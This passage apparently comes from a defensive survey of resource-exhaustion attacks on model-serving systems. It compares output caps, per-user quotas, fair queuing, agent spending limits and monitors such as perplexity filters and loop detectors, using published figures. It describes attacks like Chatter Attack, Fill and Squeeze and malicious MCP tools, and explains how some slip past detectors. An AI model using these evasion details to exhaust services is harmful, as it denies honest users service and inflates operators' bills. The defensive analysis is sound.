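A language model takes one decode step for each output token, so an output cap also limits decoding work. Memory use summed over those steps grows with the square of the answer's length, so halving the cap reduces the maximum memory use over time to about a quarter. Users who need answers longer than the cap get them cut off. The cap doesn't limit the work of processing the prompt (prefill), and an attacker can still send many requests that each reach the cap.

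Asking the model to be brief is a weaker control. Gu and colleagues describe a prompting method, Concise CoT, that shortened answers by about 48%. They also describe CoT-Valve, which adjusts the model's weights. On school mathematics problems, it shortened the reasoning from 741 tokens to 225 and reduced accuracy by less than 0.2%. These methods save money on ordinary questions, but neither guarantees a maximum length. The model may exceed the requested length, and a malicious user may be able to override the instruction. Gu and colleagues consider the methods' robustness against reasoning attacks unproven.

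### What a reasoning cap costs honest users

A hard cap on reasoning tokens guarantees a maximum, but legitimate questions can need as much reasoning as an attack. Suppose a service receives 900 easy questions, 80 hard ones and 20 attacks. The hard questions need between 2,000 and 34,000 tokens, spread evenly, so they average 18,000, about what DeepSeek-R1 used on competition mathematics. The attacks run until they reach the cap, and any question that reaches the cap gets no answer.

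| Reasoning cap | Tokens used by attacks | Hard questions cut off | Tokens used on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 1,280,000 | 0 of 80 | 0 |
| 34,000 | 680,000 | 0 of 80 | 0 |
| 26,000 | 520,000 | 20 of 80 | 520,000 |
| 18,000 | 360,000 | 40 of 80 | 720,000 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 60 of 80 | 600,000 |

Lowering the cap from 64,000 to 34,000 tokens almost halves the tokens used by attacks without cutting off any legitimate questions. Lowering it to 18,000 saves another 320,000 attack tokens but cuts off half the hard questions. The service then uses twice as many tokens on legitimate questions it never answers as on attacks.

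The numbers are invented, but the real choice may be no easier. ReasoningBomb's puzzles made models generate only 1.6 times as many tokens as competition mathematics problems did, so any cap that stopped most of the puzzles would also cut off many of the mathematics problems.

A cap could instead depend on the question. Conformal Thinking, by Gu and colleagues, stops the model when it is confident enough or seems unlikely to benefit from more reasoning, and offers a statistical guarantee under stated assumptions. Such guarantees usually require future questions to resemble the ones used to set the rule, and an attacker would choose questions unlike those.

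### PD3F

*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases the limit on the resources each user's earlier requests consumed. It gives every user a separate queue and a reputation score. After each request, it compares measures such as running time, GPU use, memory and output length with those of past ordinary requests. Heavy and unusual requests lower the score, and light ones raise it. In each round, the server takes requests from the users with the highest scores.

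The score also sets a soft limit on the length of the user's answers:

Lᵤ = L_min + (Sᵤ ÷ S₀) × (L_max − L_min)

PD3F gives each user a soft limit on answer length, set between twice the average answer length and the service's output cap according to how the user's score compares with a new user's. If answers average 300 tokens and the cap is 8,192, a user with half the starting score has a soft limit of about 4,400 tokens, halfway between 600 and 8,192. Past that point, PD3F makes the end-of-sequence token more likely, especially if the text repeats itself. The answer can still continue up to the output cap, which is the only hard limit.

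According to the abstract, PD3F improved users' access to the service by up to 500%. This is the increase in honest requests completed per minute during the AutoDoS attack, relative to a server that handles requests in order of arrival. The improvement was about 200% relative to a server that takes turns between users, so turn-taking alone would have at least doubled the number of honest requests completed. The main tests simulated 10 users with 5 requests each on local servers.

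The group describes PD3F as non-intrusive when there is no attack. On five of the six models, the number of requests completed per minute changed by between −5% and +24%. On Llama-70B, however, it fell from 0.63 to 0.38, and the same 50 requests took 67% longer, so honest users of that model would get slower service even when there is no attack.

A new user starts with the full score and therefore the full output cap, so an attacker who keeps opening accounts could avoid most of the penalties.

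### Dividing a server among customers

Services commonly limit how many requests a customer can send, but these rate limits don't cap the work in each request. OWASP's 2025 guidance, summarised in SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models*, recommends rate limits and quotas among other safeguards.

**KV cache quotas.** Wang and colleagues suggest defending against Fill and Squeeze by limiting each customer's share of the KV cache so that no one customer can fill it. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes dividing the cache first among an organisation's departments and then among users' sessions.

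A fixed quota restricts customers with long documents. The 48 GB card described earlier has room for about 182,000 tokens of Qwen3-8B's cache, so 20 customers with equal shares would get 9,100 tokens each. None of them could run a single request of 32,768 tokens, even if the other 19 were idle. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, lists memory budgets for individual sessions as an open question.

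**Fair queuing** avoids idle capacity by changing the order in which requests are served. The Virtual Token Counter, which *Equinox* (2025) describes, adds up each customer's input and output tokens and gives priority to the customer with the lowest total. Heavy users, including honest ones, wait longer. *Equinox* notes that the method is also imprecise, because requests with the same number of tokens can take different amounts of work.

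Fair queuing evens out service over time, but it doesn't limit how long any one request waits. In *Token Latency Fairness*, Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026) ran a heavy client alongside a light one. Their results imply that the light client waited about 210 seconds for its first token on ordinary SGLang and about 90 seconds with the Virtual Token Counter. With their system, FairInference, it waited 3.2 seconds.

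FairInference gives each token a deadline, which is the time the token would take if the client had an equal share of the machine to itself, plus a fixed allowance. It reserves cache space for each client, but only for the part of the client's share that it could not restore within the allowance. If a client's share is 20,000 tokens and the server can restore 15,000 in time, it reserves 5,000 and lets other clients borrow the other 15,000. The guarantee covers only clients who stay within their share, and only up to a certain rate of incoming prompts. It is also weaker for clients whose small requests would run very fast on a machine of their own.

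**Letting small requests pass.** When a large request doesn't fit in memory, the server could admit smaller requests queued behind it. This removes the head-of-line blocking that caused most of the waiting in Fill and Squeeze, but the large request may wait much longer. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could send small requests to take up the freed memory. Answers already in progress would also stay slow, because the cache would still be full. Wang and colleagues left measuring these effects to future work.

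Per-customer limits depend on telling customers apart, since an attacker with 20 accounts gets 20 shares. Gu and colleagues describe a defence called Bounded Escalation, which protects the cloud model in the GateDrain attack. Per-source limits protected authenticated clients but did not limit the total work from a flood of false identities. Adding a shared limit for all untrusted requests reduced the delay of the slowest 1% of honest requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the cloud then rejected 52.1% of honest unauthenticated requests, up from 2.8%.

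### Spending and call limits for agents

An agent can stay under the output cap at every step and still run up a large bill, so its operator needs limits on the whole task. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied malicious tools whose long replies add to the conversation that the agent sends back at every step. If the initial prompt has P tokens and each reply has T, then N calls process

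N × P + (N(N − 1) ÷ 2) × T

input tokens. With 15 calls and replies of 8,000 tokens, the replies alone account for 840,000 tokens, even though the tool sent only 120,000.

Attack sessions in their tests cost up to $3.40, and 51 of 69 cost more than $0.10. Nine ordinary sessions cost at most $0.025, but a spending limit of $0.10 can still be too low for longer tasks. In a separate test with 24 such tasks, agents under a fixed $0.10 limit completed only 13. They completed 22 when the program running the agent extended the budget after checking that the task had progressed. The short sessions were a poor guide to how much legitimate work can cost, and energy cut-offs have the same problem. Extending the budget solves it only if a malicious tool can't fake progress.

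A spending limit of this kind blocks the next call but doesn't stop one already running, so the final bill can exceed the limit by the cost of one call. It also allows attacks that cost less than the limit. In *Clawdrain* (2026), Zhang and colleagues report that a tampered skill multiplied an agent's token use by 6 to 7. Their ordinary sessions cost $0.014 on average, so a session costing seven times as much would come to $0.098, still under the limit.

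Operators can also limit the total number of calls and how many can be made in a row. Zhang and colleagues' middle setting allowed 15 calls in total and 5 consecutive turns with tool calls. Combined with limits on spending, prompt size and prompt growth, it stopped all 41 recorded attacks they replayed, though these attacks could not adapt. A simpler ceiling of 20,000 tokens also stopped the attacks they replayed against it and interrupted none of 1,050 ordinary runs. However, it acted after 26% of the attack's cost, compared with 5% for a rule triggered by sudden growth.

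Shortening a tool's replies before they re-enter the conversation reduces the cost of every later call. In tests with two providers, keeping full replies cost 21 to 30% more than replacing old ones with short summaries. When old replies were deleted entirely, agents completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on them, compared with 10 or 11 with summaries.

Zhang and colleagues also scanned 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and related software and found visible signs of such a limit in only 71. This is weak evidence that agents lack limits, because limits belong mainly in the program that runs the agent, not in the tool server.

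### Limits on one stage and on the whole pipeline

A limit on one stage does not protect the others. In a test of TrackShield with a tracker that also recognises objects by their appearance, the recognition step ran before the caps applied. Gu and colleagues report that this step accounted for about 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds of tracking time under attack.

A limit on each frame doesn't limit the total that builds up across frames. If a tracker accepts 100 objects per frame and stores each for 30 frames, false objects that keep changing position can fill its memory with about 3,000 tracks.

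Limits on separate stages can also multiply. If an agent may start 10 sub-agents, each sub-agent may make 10 model calls, and each call may produce 4,000 tokens, one request can produce 400,000 tokens without exceeding any of these limits. To cap the total, the operator needs a single budget for each request, shared by all stages. Gu and colleagues found no defence shown to contain an attack across a whole pipeline.

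A pipeline that stays within its limits may still fail its users. Gu and colleagues describe AESOP, an attack on a system of several connected models. When they tried batching, limited buffers and confidence thresholds as defences, the system either lost most of its throughput or discarded 96.7% of its data.

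## What monitoring can detect

Unlike a limit on work, a monitor is meant to block only hostile requests. This works only if an attack moves some signal further than ordinary inputs do. Most papers report how far an attack moves a signal, but few report how much the signal varies without an attack.

### Answers and delays on a device

Many attacks are designed to leave a device's answers correct and on time, so the most obvious checks may not detect them. Gu and colleagues warn that monitoring answer quality alone may miss such an attack, and they suggest also monitoring timing, repetition, cut-off answers, confidence and shifts in the inputs.

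The attacks on spiking networks in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* would be hard to spot from the networks' answers. On hand gestures, the version tailored to each recording reduced the number of correct answers by only about four across 264 test recordings. The owner of a camera in use has no list of correct answers to check against, so couldn't measure a drop that small. The fixed mask caused more mistakes, which users might notice, but its effect on delay was inconsistent. The network's label settled about 42 time steps later for written digits (out of 300), 12 later for gestures (out of 1,450) and 7 earlier for spoken digits (out of 250).

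Timing is more useful for object detectors, but the monitor has to time each stage separately. TrackFlood slowed the tracker while the detector's running time stayed within 1% of normal.

### Counting the work itself

Some attacks change an internal count so much that a simple threshold should catch them. Groundswell raised the number of candidate boxes in an object detector from 101 to about 19,000, and DeepSloth raised the share of images a small device sent to the cloud from 5% to 96%. An attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it, but would then cause less extra work.

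Zero activations are a weaker signal. The sponge images of 2020 raised the GPU's energy use by less than its readings normally vary, so a power meter on that GPU would probably have missed them.

In spiking networks, a counter of synaptic operations (SynOps) directly measures most of the energy use. The tailored attack multiplied SynOps by 1.5 to 2.6, and the fixed mask multiplied them by 1.09 to 1.24. Whether a counter could reveal these increases depends on how much SynOps vary between ordinary recordings, and the paper gives only averages. On gestures, the individual increases averaged a factor of 2.60, but total energy over the test set rose by a factor of only 2.47. The two numbers would match if every recording normally took the same energy. The gap therefore means that recordings differ and that those with lower energy use tended to rise by a larger factor, but it doesn't show how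 widely they differ.

If the standard deviation is 20% of the average, the tailored attack would move a recording by 2.5 to 8 standard deviations, which a counter could often detect from one recording. The mask's 9% increase on gestures would be less than half a standard deviation, too small to detect from one recording. Averaging 100 recordings would reduce the random error to 2%, making the 9% increase detectable. But averaging doesn't remove slow changes. A camera in a busy room records more movement in the afternoon than at night, which also raises the average.

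A power meter on the battery is less sensitive than a SynOp counter because it also measures idle power. On a chip with high idle power, the mask would barely change the meter's reading.

The mask flips the same positions in every recording, so a different monitor could find it quickly by adding up recordings position by position. If a position normally holds an event in 1% of recordings, the chance of an event there in ten unrelated recordings in a row is one in 10²⁰. For gestures, the monitor would need 47.5 million counters, or 32,768 if it added up each pixel's events over time, though the result would be less precise. No published study seems to have tested either kind of detector against these attacks. In their paper, Raptis and Stratigopoulos leave input monitoring to future work.

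### Odd-looking prompts

Services that run language models can check a prompt before spending much computation on it. The most common check uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ))

where n is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to token tᵢ after reading the earlier ones. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Optimised gibberish scores far higher than ordinary text.

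Wang and colleagues, who developed FragToken, ran five detectors on 50 requests and answers for each of several attacks. Two examine the prompt. One measures its perplexity, and the other, ONION, deletes each word in turn and flags the prompt if the rest reads much more naturally without it. A third detector measures how many three-token sequences in the answer are repeats. The remaining two check for loops in the model's activations. The table gives the percentage of requests that each detector flagged and, in the last column, the percentage flagged by at least one of the five.

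| Requests | Perplexity | ONION | Repetition | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 4 | 4 | 22 |
| Plain request for a detailed answer | 0 | 10 | 2 | 24 |
| LLMEffiChecker | 56 | 56 | 28 | 84 |
| Engorgio | 100 | 52 | 2 | 100 |
| LoopLLM | 24 | 68 | 42 | 92 |
| Model poisoned to repeat itself | 8 | 24 | 100 | 100 |
| FragToken | 4 | 4 | 4 | 18 |

The perplexity check caught every Engorgio prompt but none of the plain requests for detail, which lengthened the answers almost as much as LoopLLM did. Each row covers 50 requests, so the difference between 22% and 24% in the last column is one request.

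Combining detectors catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. Five independent checks that each flag 4 to 6% of ordinary requests would together flag about 22%, which matches what Wang and colleagues found. Few services could accept false alarms on more than a fifth of their ordinary requests.

Miao and colleagues found that a perplexity filter only partly stopped Chatter Attack, which places 20 odd tokens before an ordinary question. One likely reason is that perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt. If the odd tokens have a perplexity of 10,000 and the question has a perplexity of 20, the whole prompt's perplexity is about 450 with a 20-token question and about 95 with a 60-token question. The FragToken tests used a threshold of 174, which would catch the odd tokens with the short question but miss them with the long one. A filter could score short stretches of the prompt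 instead, but it would flag more legitimate prompts that contain a line of code or a list of names.

Liu and colleagues report that their combined input and output detectors caught every AutoDoS prompt but missed more than 98% of ReasoningBomb puzzles.

A service could also compare a customer's prompts with one another. When Liu and colleagues trained their puzzle writer without a reward for variety, the average similarity between its puzzles was 0.99, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. With the reward at full weight, it was 0.54. A comparison would therefore more easily catch attackers who don't vary their prompts. It might also flag legitimate applications, because many send the same long instructions with every request.

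### Repetition and loops

A repetition check works well when an attack makes the model repeat itself. It flagged every answer from the poisoned model above, but only 42% of LoopLLM's. A check for single repeated tokens also largely missed the version of LoopLLM that repeats a five-token phrase.

*Breaking the Loop* describes a detector that uses the model's internal activations, which the operator of an open model can access. For every token, it records which neurons are active and finds the other token in the text with the most similar pattern. The closest match agrees on about 85% of neurons in ordinary text and more than 95% in a loop. Once an answer reaches 400 tokens, a small classifier uses these similarities to decide whether to stop it. Each decision takes 0.36 milliseconds, much less than the time to generate a token.

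| Model | Loops caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 98.6% | 1.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 2.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 97.1% | 3.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 91.6% | 5.2% |
| Llama2-7B | 60.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama2-13B | 50.0% | 0.0% |

With a cap of 2,000 tokens, stopping a loop at 400 would prevent 80% of its output. On average, the detector caught 82.9% of loops and raised false alarms on 2.6% of other answers. The variation between models matters more than the average, because an operator of Llama2-13B would miss half the loops. The researchers found the prompts that caused the loops by an evolutionary search over random tokens, and did not try to create loops that the detector would miss.

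The FragToken tests included two detectors inspired by this one. They flagged 22% and 42% of LoopLLM's answers, but this is poor evidence about the original detector because both looked at only the first eight tokens of each answer, before most loops could have started. Wang and colleagues also trained and tested the classifier version on the same answers, which gave it an unfair advantage.

Chatter Attack makes a model keep reconsidering the problem in different words, which avoids exact repetition. Miao and colleagues flagged an answer if more than half of its four-token sequences were repeats, or if it compressed to less than a tenth of its size. This check flagged only ten answers in the entire test. They also asked a language model to judge whether finished reasoning was excessive, and it missed up to 65.6% of the attacks. Excessive reasoning is hard to identify because difficult problems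 also normally require long reasoning. A detector that compares activations might recognise the same thought in new words, but this is untested.

### Length compared with the task

All attacks that lengthen outputs raise the token count, which is harder to disguise than the wording. Choosing a baseline is difficult, however. In the ShareGPT collection of real conversations, 78% of answers had fewer than about 400 tokens and over 99.7% had fewer than 2,000. Flagging answers that reach 2,000 tokens would therefore suit an ordinary chat service, but it would also flag a reasoning model's answers to most competition mathematics problems.

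Miao and colleagues tested the black-box version of Chatter Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and measured average output on four sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Ordinary tokens | Tokens under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 |
| Paid professional work (GDPval) | 1,888 | 5,703 | 3.0 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 3,267 | 10,577 | 3.2 |
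| Work in a computer terminal (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 5,980 | 15,316 | 2.6 |

A single threshold of 3,000 tokens would miss the average attack on school mathematics problems and flag the average legitimate terminal task. A separate baseline for each task would work better, but the service must recognise the task from the prompt. An attacker can exploit this by sending a prompt that looks like a hard task.

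Even the same prompt can produce outputs of very different lengths. Liu and colleagues ran each prompt three times. On short factual questions, Nemotron-3's outputs averaged 4,464 tokens, and the longest answer to a question was on average about 7,700 tokens longer than the shortest. GPT-5 varied less, with an average output of 1,232 tokens and an average difference of about 590.

Output length is the most useful signal when a service does only one task. If a captioner that normally writes 9 tokens suddenly writes 227, the change is easy to notice. Length is a weaker signal for vision-language services that accept any question, as it is for chat services.

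For FragToken, the better measure is the token inflation ratio described earlier. It averaged 1.00 for every unaltered model on every set of questions, and at least 1.47 for the altered models. Few signals vary so little normally, though Wang and colleagues did not test the ratio as a detector.

### Memory, queues and waiting times

Miao and colleagues also recorded what an operator would see on a server under attack. Requests arrived every 2 to 4 seconds, and 10% of them were malicious.

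| Signal | Ordinary traffic | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Running requests | 2.2 | 17.4 |
| KV cache in use | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Time to first token | 22.4 ms | 40.1 ms |
| Tokens per second | 78.8 | 60.3 |

The share of the KV cache in use rose more than a hundredfold, to 17.3%, while users would hardly have noticed the extra 18 milliseconds. Memory use therefore seems to be the better early warning, although the rise was so large partly because the normal load was very light. Wang and colleagues, who developed Fill and Squeeze, monitored a commercial deployment of a 235-billion-parameter model without attacking it. KV cache use ranged from 0.2% to 1.4% in quiet periods and from 3% to 63% in busy ones, so 17.3% would have looked normal during a busy period. Fill and Squeeze holds cache use at 97.5 to 100%, well above that range, but users are already waiting by the time it gets that high.

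In the same group's tests, ordinary traffic caused no preemptions, while Fill and Squeeze caused hundreds or more. But a busy server can also run out of memory without being attacked, and the ordinary traffic in these tests never put the server under that much memory pressure.

An average waiting time can hide a delay that affects few users, so operators usually also watch the 99th percentile, the wait that 99% of requests do not exceed. That figure can also miss an attack. When LoopLLM ran against the DeepSeek model, the average time to first token rose from 0.08 to 1.07 seconds, but the 99th percentile was only 0.56 seconds, so the slowest 1% of requests must have waited more than 50 seconds on average. Operators need the average, the 99th percentile and the longest wait to detect delays like these.

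The number of requests is a poor sign of an attack. On Qwen3-8B, 4,613 Engorgio requests did not lengthen the average wait, while 73 requests from the strongest version of Fill and Squeeze raised it to 36 seconds. A better sign is a queue that grows while the number of running requests stays flat and the cache is full. An ordinary surge in traffic can produce the same pattern, but it normally brings many more requests.

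None of these signals identifies the attacker. Because vLLM usually preempts the latest arrivals first, many of the preempted requests may belong to honest users. Wang and colleagues suggest tracking each customer's ratio of output to input tokens, but have not tested this. Measured ratios suggest that it would work badly, because a monitor looking for high ratios would flag honest factual questions first. In Liu and colleagues' tests, ordinary factual questions had a ratio of 36, while AutoDoS prompts had a ratio of only 2.2. Wang and colleagues' plain requests for long answers had an average ratio of 11.8.

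Adding up each customer's memory use over time should work better because it measures how much memory is unavailable to other users. Customers with long documents would also rank high, so the total can identify heavy users but not why they use so much memory.

### Spending and test calls

A company that rents a model may be able to monitor only its account. A stolen key causes a sudden change in spending, and a faster alarm saves more money. In the Jet Night case, the victim may have lost about $125,000 an hour for eight hours, so a daily report would have arrived too late. Legitimate use can also jump overnight, for example when a company launches a coding agent, so someone who knows what the company is doing needs to review the alarms.

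Thieves usually test stolen access before selling it, as in the resale operation Pillar Security described. One short test request may cost a fraction of a cent, so a spending alarm would miss it. A better sign is a call from an unfamiliar address, or to a model or region the company has never used. These signs can reveal a stolen key before a large bill arrives, but none of the security companies' published cases includes an error rate for them.

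Account monitors are less likely to find crafted inputs. A poisoned document that doubles the cost of some requests does not change the key or the address, and the rise in spending may fall within the normal range for the month.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests, and one request in 10,000 is an attack. A million requests then include 100 attacks and 999,900 ordinary requests. The detector raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones:

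95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The share depends heavily on how common attacks are.

| Attacks among all requests | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |

Experiments on servers often make 10% of requests hostile, as in the last row. A detector that looks reliable in these experiments could be almost useless on a service where attacks are rare. At the average error rates from *Breaking the Loop*, if one request in 10,000 were an attack, only about 0.3% of alarms would be real.

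For half the alarms to be real at that rate of attack, the detector can wrongly flag only about one ordinary request in 10,500. None of the tests described here was large enough to show a rate that low. A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 ordinary requests could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 6%. Showing with reasonable confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 ordinary requests without a false alarm.

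Requiring two detectors to flag a request before raising an alarm would help if their mistakes were independent. Two such detectors with the error rates above would catch about 90 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 100 ordinary requests, so nearly half the alarms would be real. In practice, an ordinary request for a long proof could trigger both a length check and a reasoning judge, so the improvement would be smaller.

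Monitoring accounts instead of single requests also helps, because an attacker usually sends many requests. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest account that sends 50 requests would have a 1.4% chance of raising three or more alarms, while an account that sends 50 attacks would raise about 47. The rule has to use the share of requests flagged, not the number, because an honest account that sends many requests will also accumulate flags. Miao and colleagues banned an account for ten minutes after three flagged answers. At the same false-alarm rate, an honest account that sends 500 requests would reach three flags about 88% of the time.

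### Blocking, slowing down and reviewing

Blocking every flagged request makes little sense when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack that takes 16 times the normal work, the attacks add 0.15% to the total work. Blocking at a 1% false-alarm rate would refuse 1% of legitimate requests to prevent that extra work. Blocking makes more sense if the attacks arrive together and fill the server's memory, because they then delay everyone.

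Slowing a suspicious request does less harm to an honest user than refusing it. Miao and colleagues tested several countermeasures on their server against an attacker with 20 accounts and 5 internet addresses. Three consecutive answers of more than 5,000 tokens each triggered the blocks and throttles.

| Response | Running requests | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 22 ms |
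| Attack, no response | 17.4 | 40 ms |
| Lower priority for accounts with a poor record | 15.6 | 27 ms |
| Throttle the account, attacker uses one | 10.2 | 42 ms |
| Throttle the account, attacker rotates | 14.3 | 44 ms |
| Block the address, attacker uses one | 7.4 | 37 ms |
| Block the address, attacker rotates | 19.3 | 44 ms |
| Ban after loops | 9.1 | 40 ms |
| Ban after excessive reasoning | 6.2 | 31 ms |
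| Stop long or doubtful answers midway | 26.0 | 68 ms |

Lowering priority brought the waiting time closest to normal, even though the attack requests still ran. It would also give a wrongly flagged customer a slower answer instead of none. Blocking worked much worse when the attacker switched between addresses. Blocking also comes late, because an attack has typically produced 10,000 to 15,000 tokens by the time a check on the finished answer can flag it.

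Some of the differences in this table are probably noise. The loop detector got three of the attacker's 20 accounts banned, each for 10 minutes of a 50-minute test. That removed about 3% of the attacker's account time, yet the number of running requests fell by almost half. Miao and colleagues report that stopping answers midway made things worse, because later attacks used up the freed capacity. But requests arrived at the same rate in every test, and the average number running equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average duration, so ending some requests early should reduce the number running. Repeated runs would show how much of each difference is real.

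A service can also push the model to end a suspicious answer sooner, as PD3F does. In Miao and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, PD3F reduced the model's average output under Chatter Attack from 13,346 tokens to 6,698, which is still about 16 times the ordinary 424. With PD3F, the model's accuracy under attack fell from 70% to 56%. When a server runs out of memory, Wang and colleagues suggest preempting the request that uses the most memory instead of the latest arrival. This would often interrupt the attacker's request, but honest users with long documents would also lose work.

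People can review only a small number of alarms. In the example above, a million requests produce 10,094 alarms, which would take a reviewer 336 hours at two minutes each. Ranking accounts by the extra work they cause would let reviewers start with the few that could matter and leave single odd requests for later. If a key may have been stolen, its owner can usually say within minutes whether the use is theirs. A temporary spending limit would contain the loss until the owner replies, without cutting off the company's own product.
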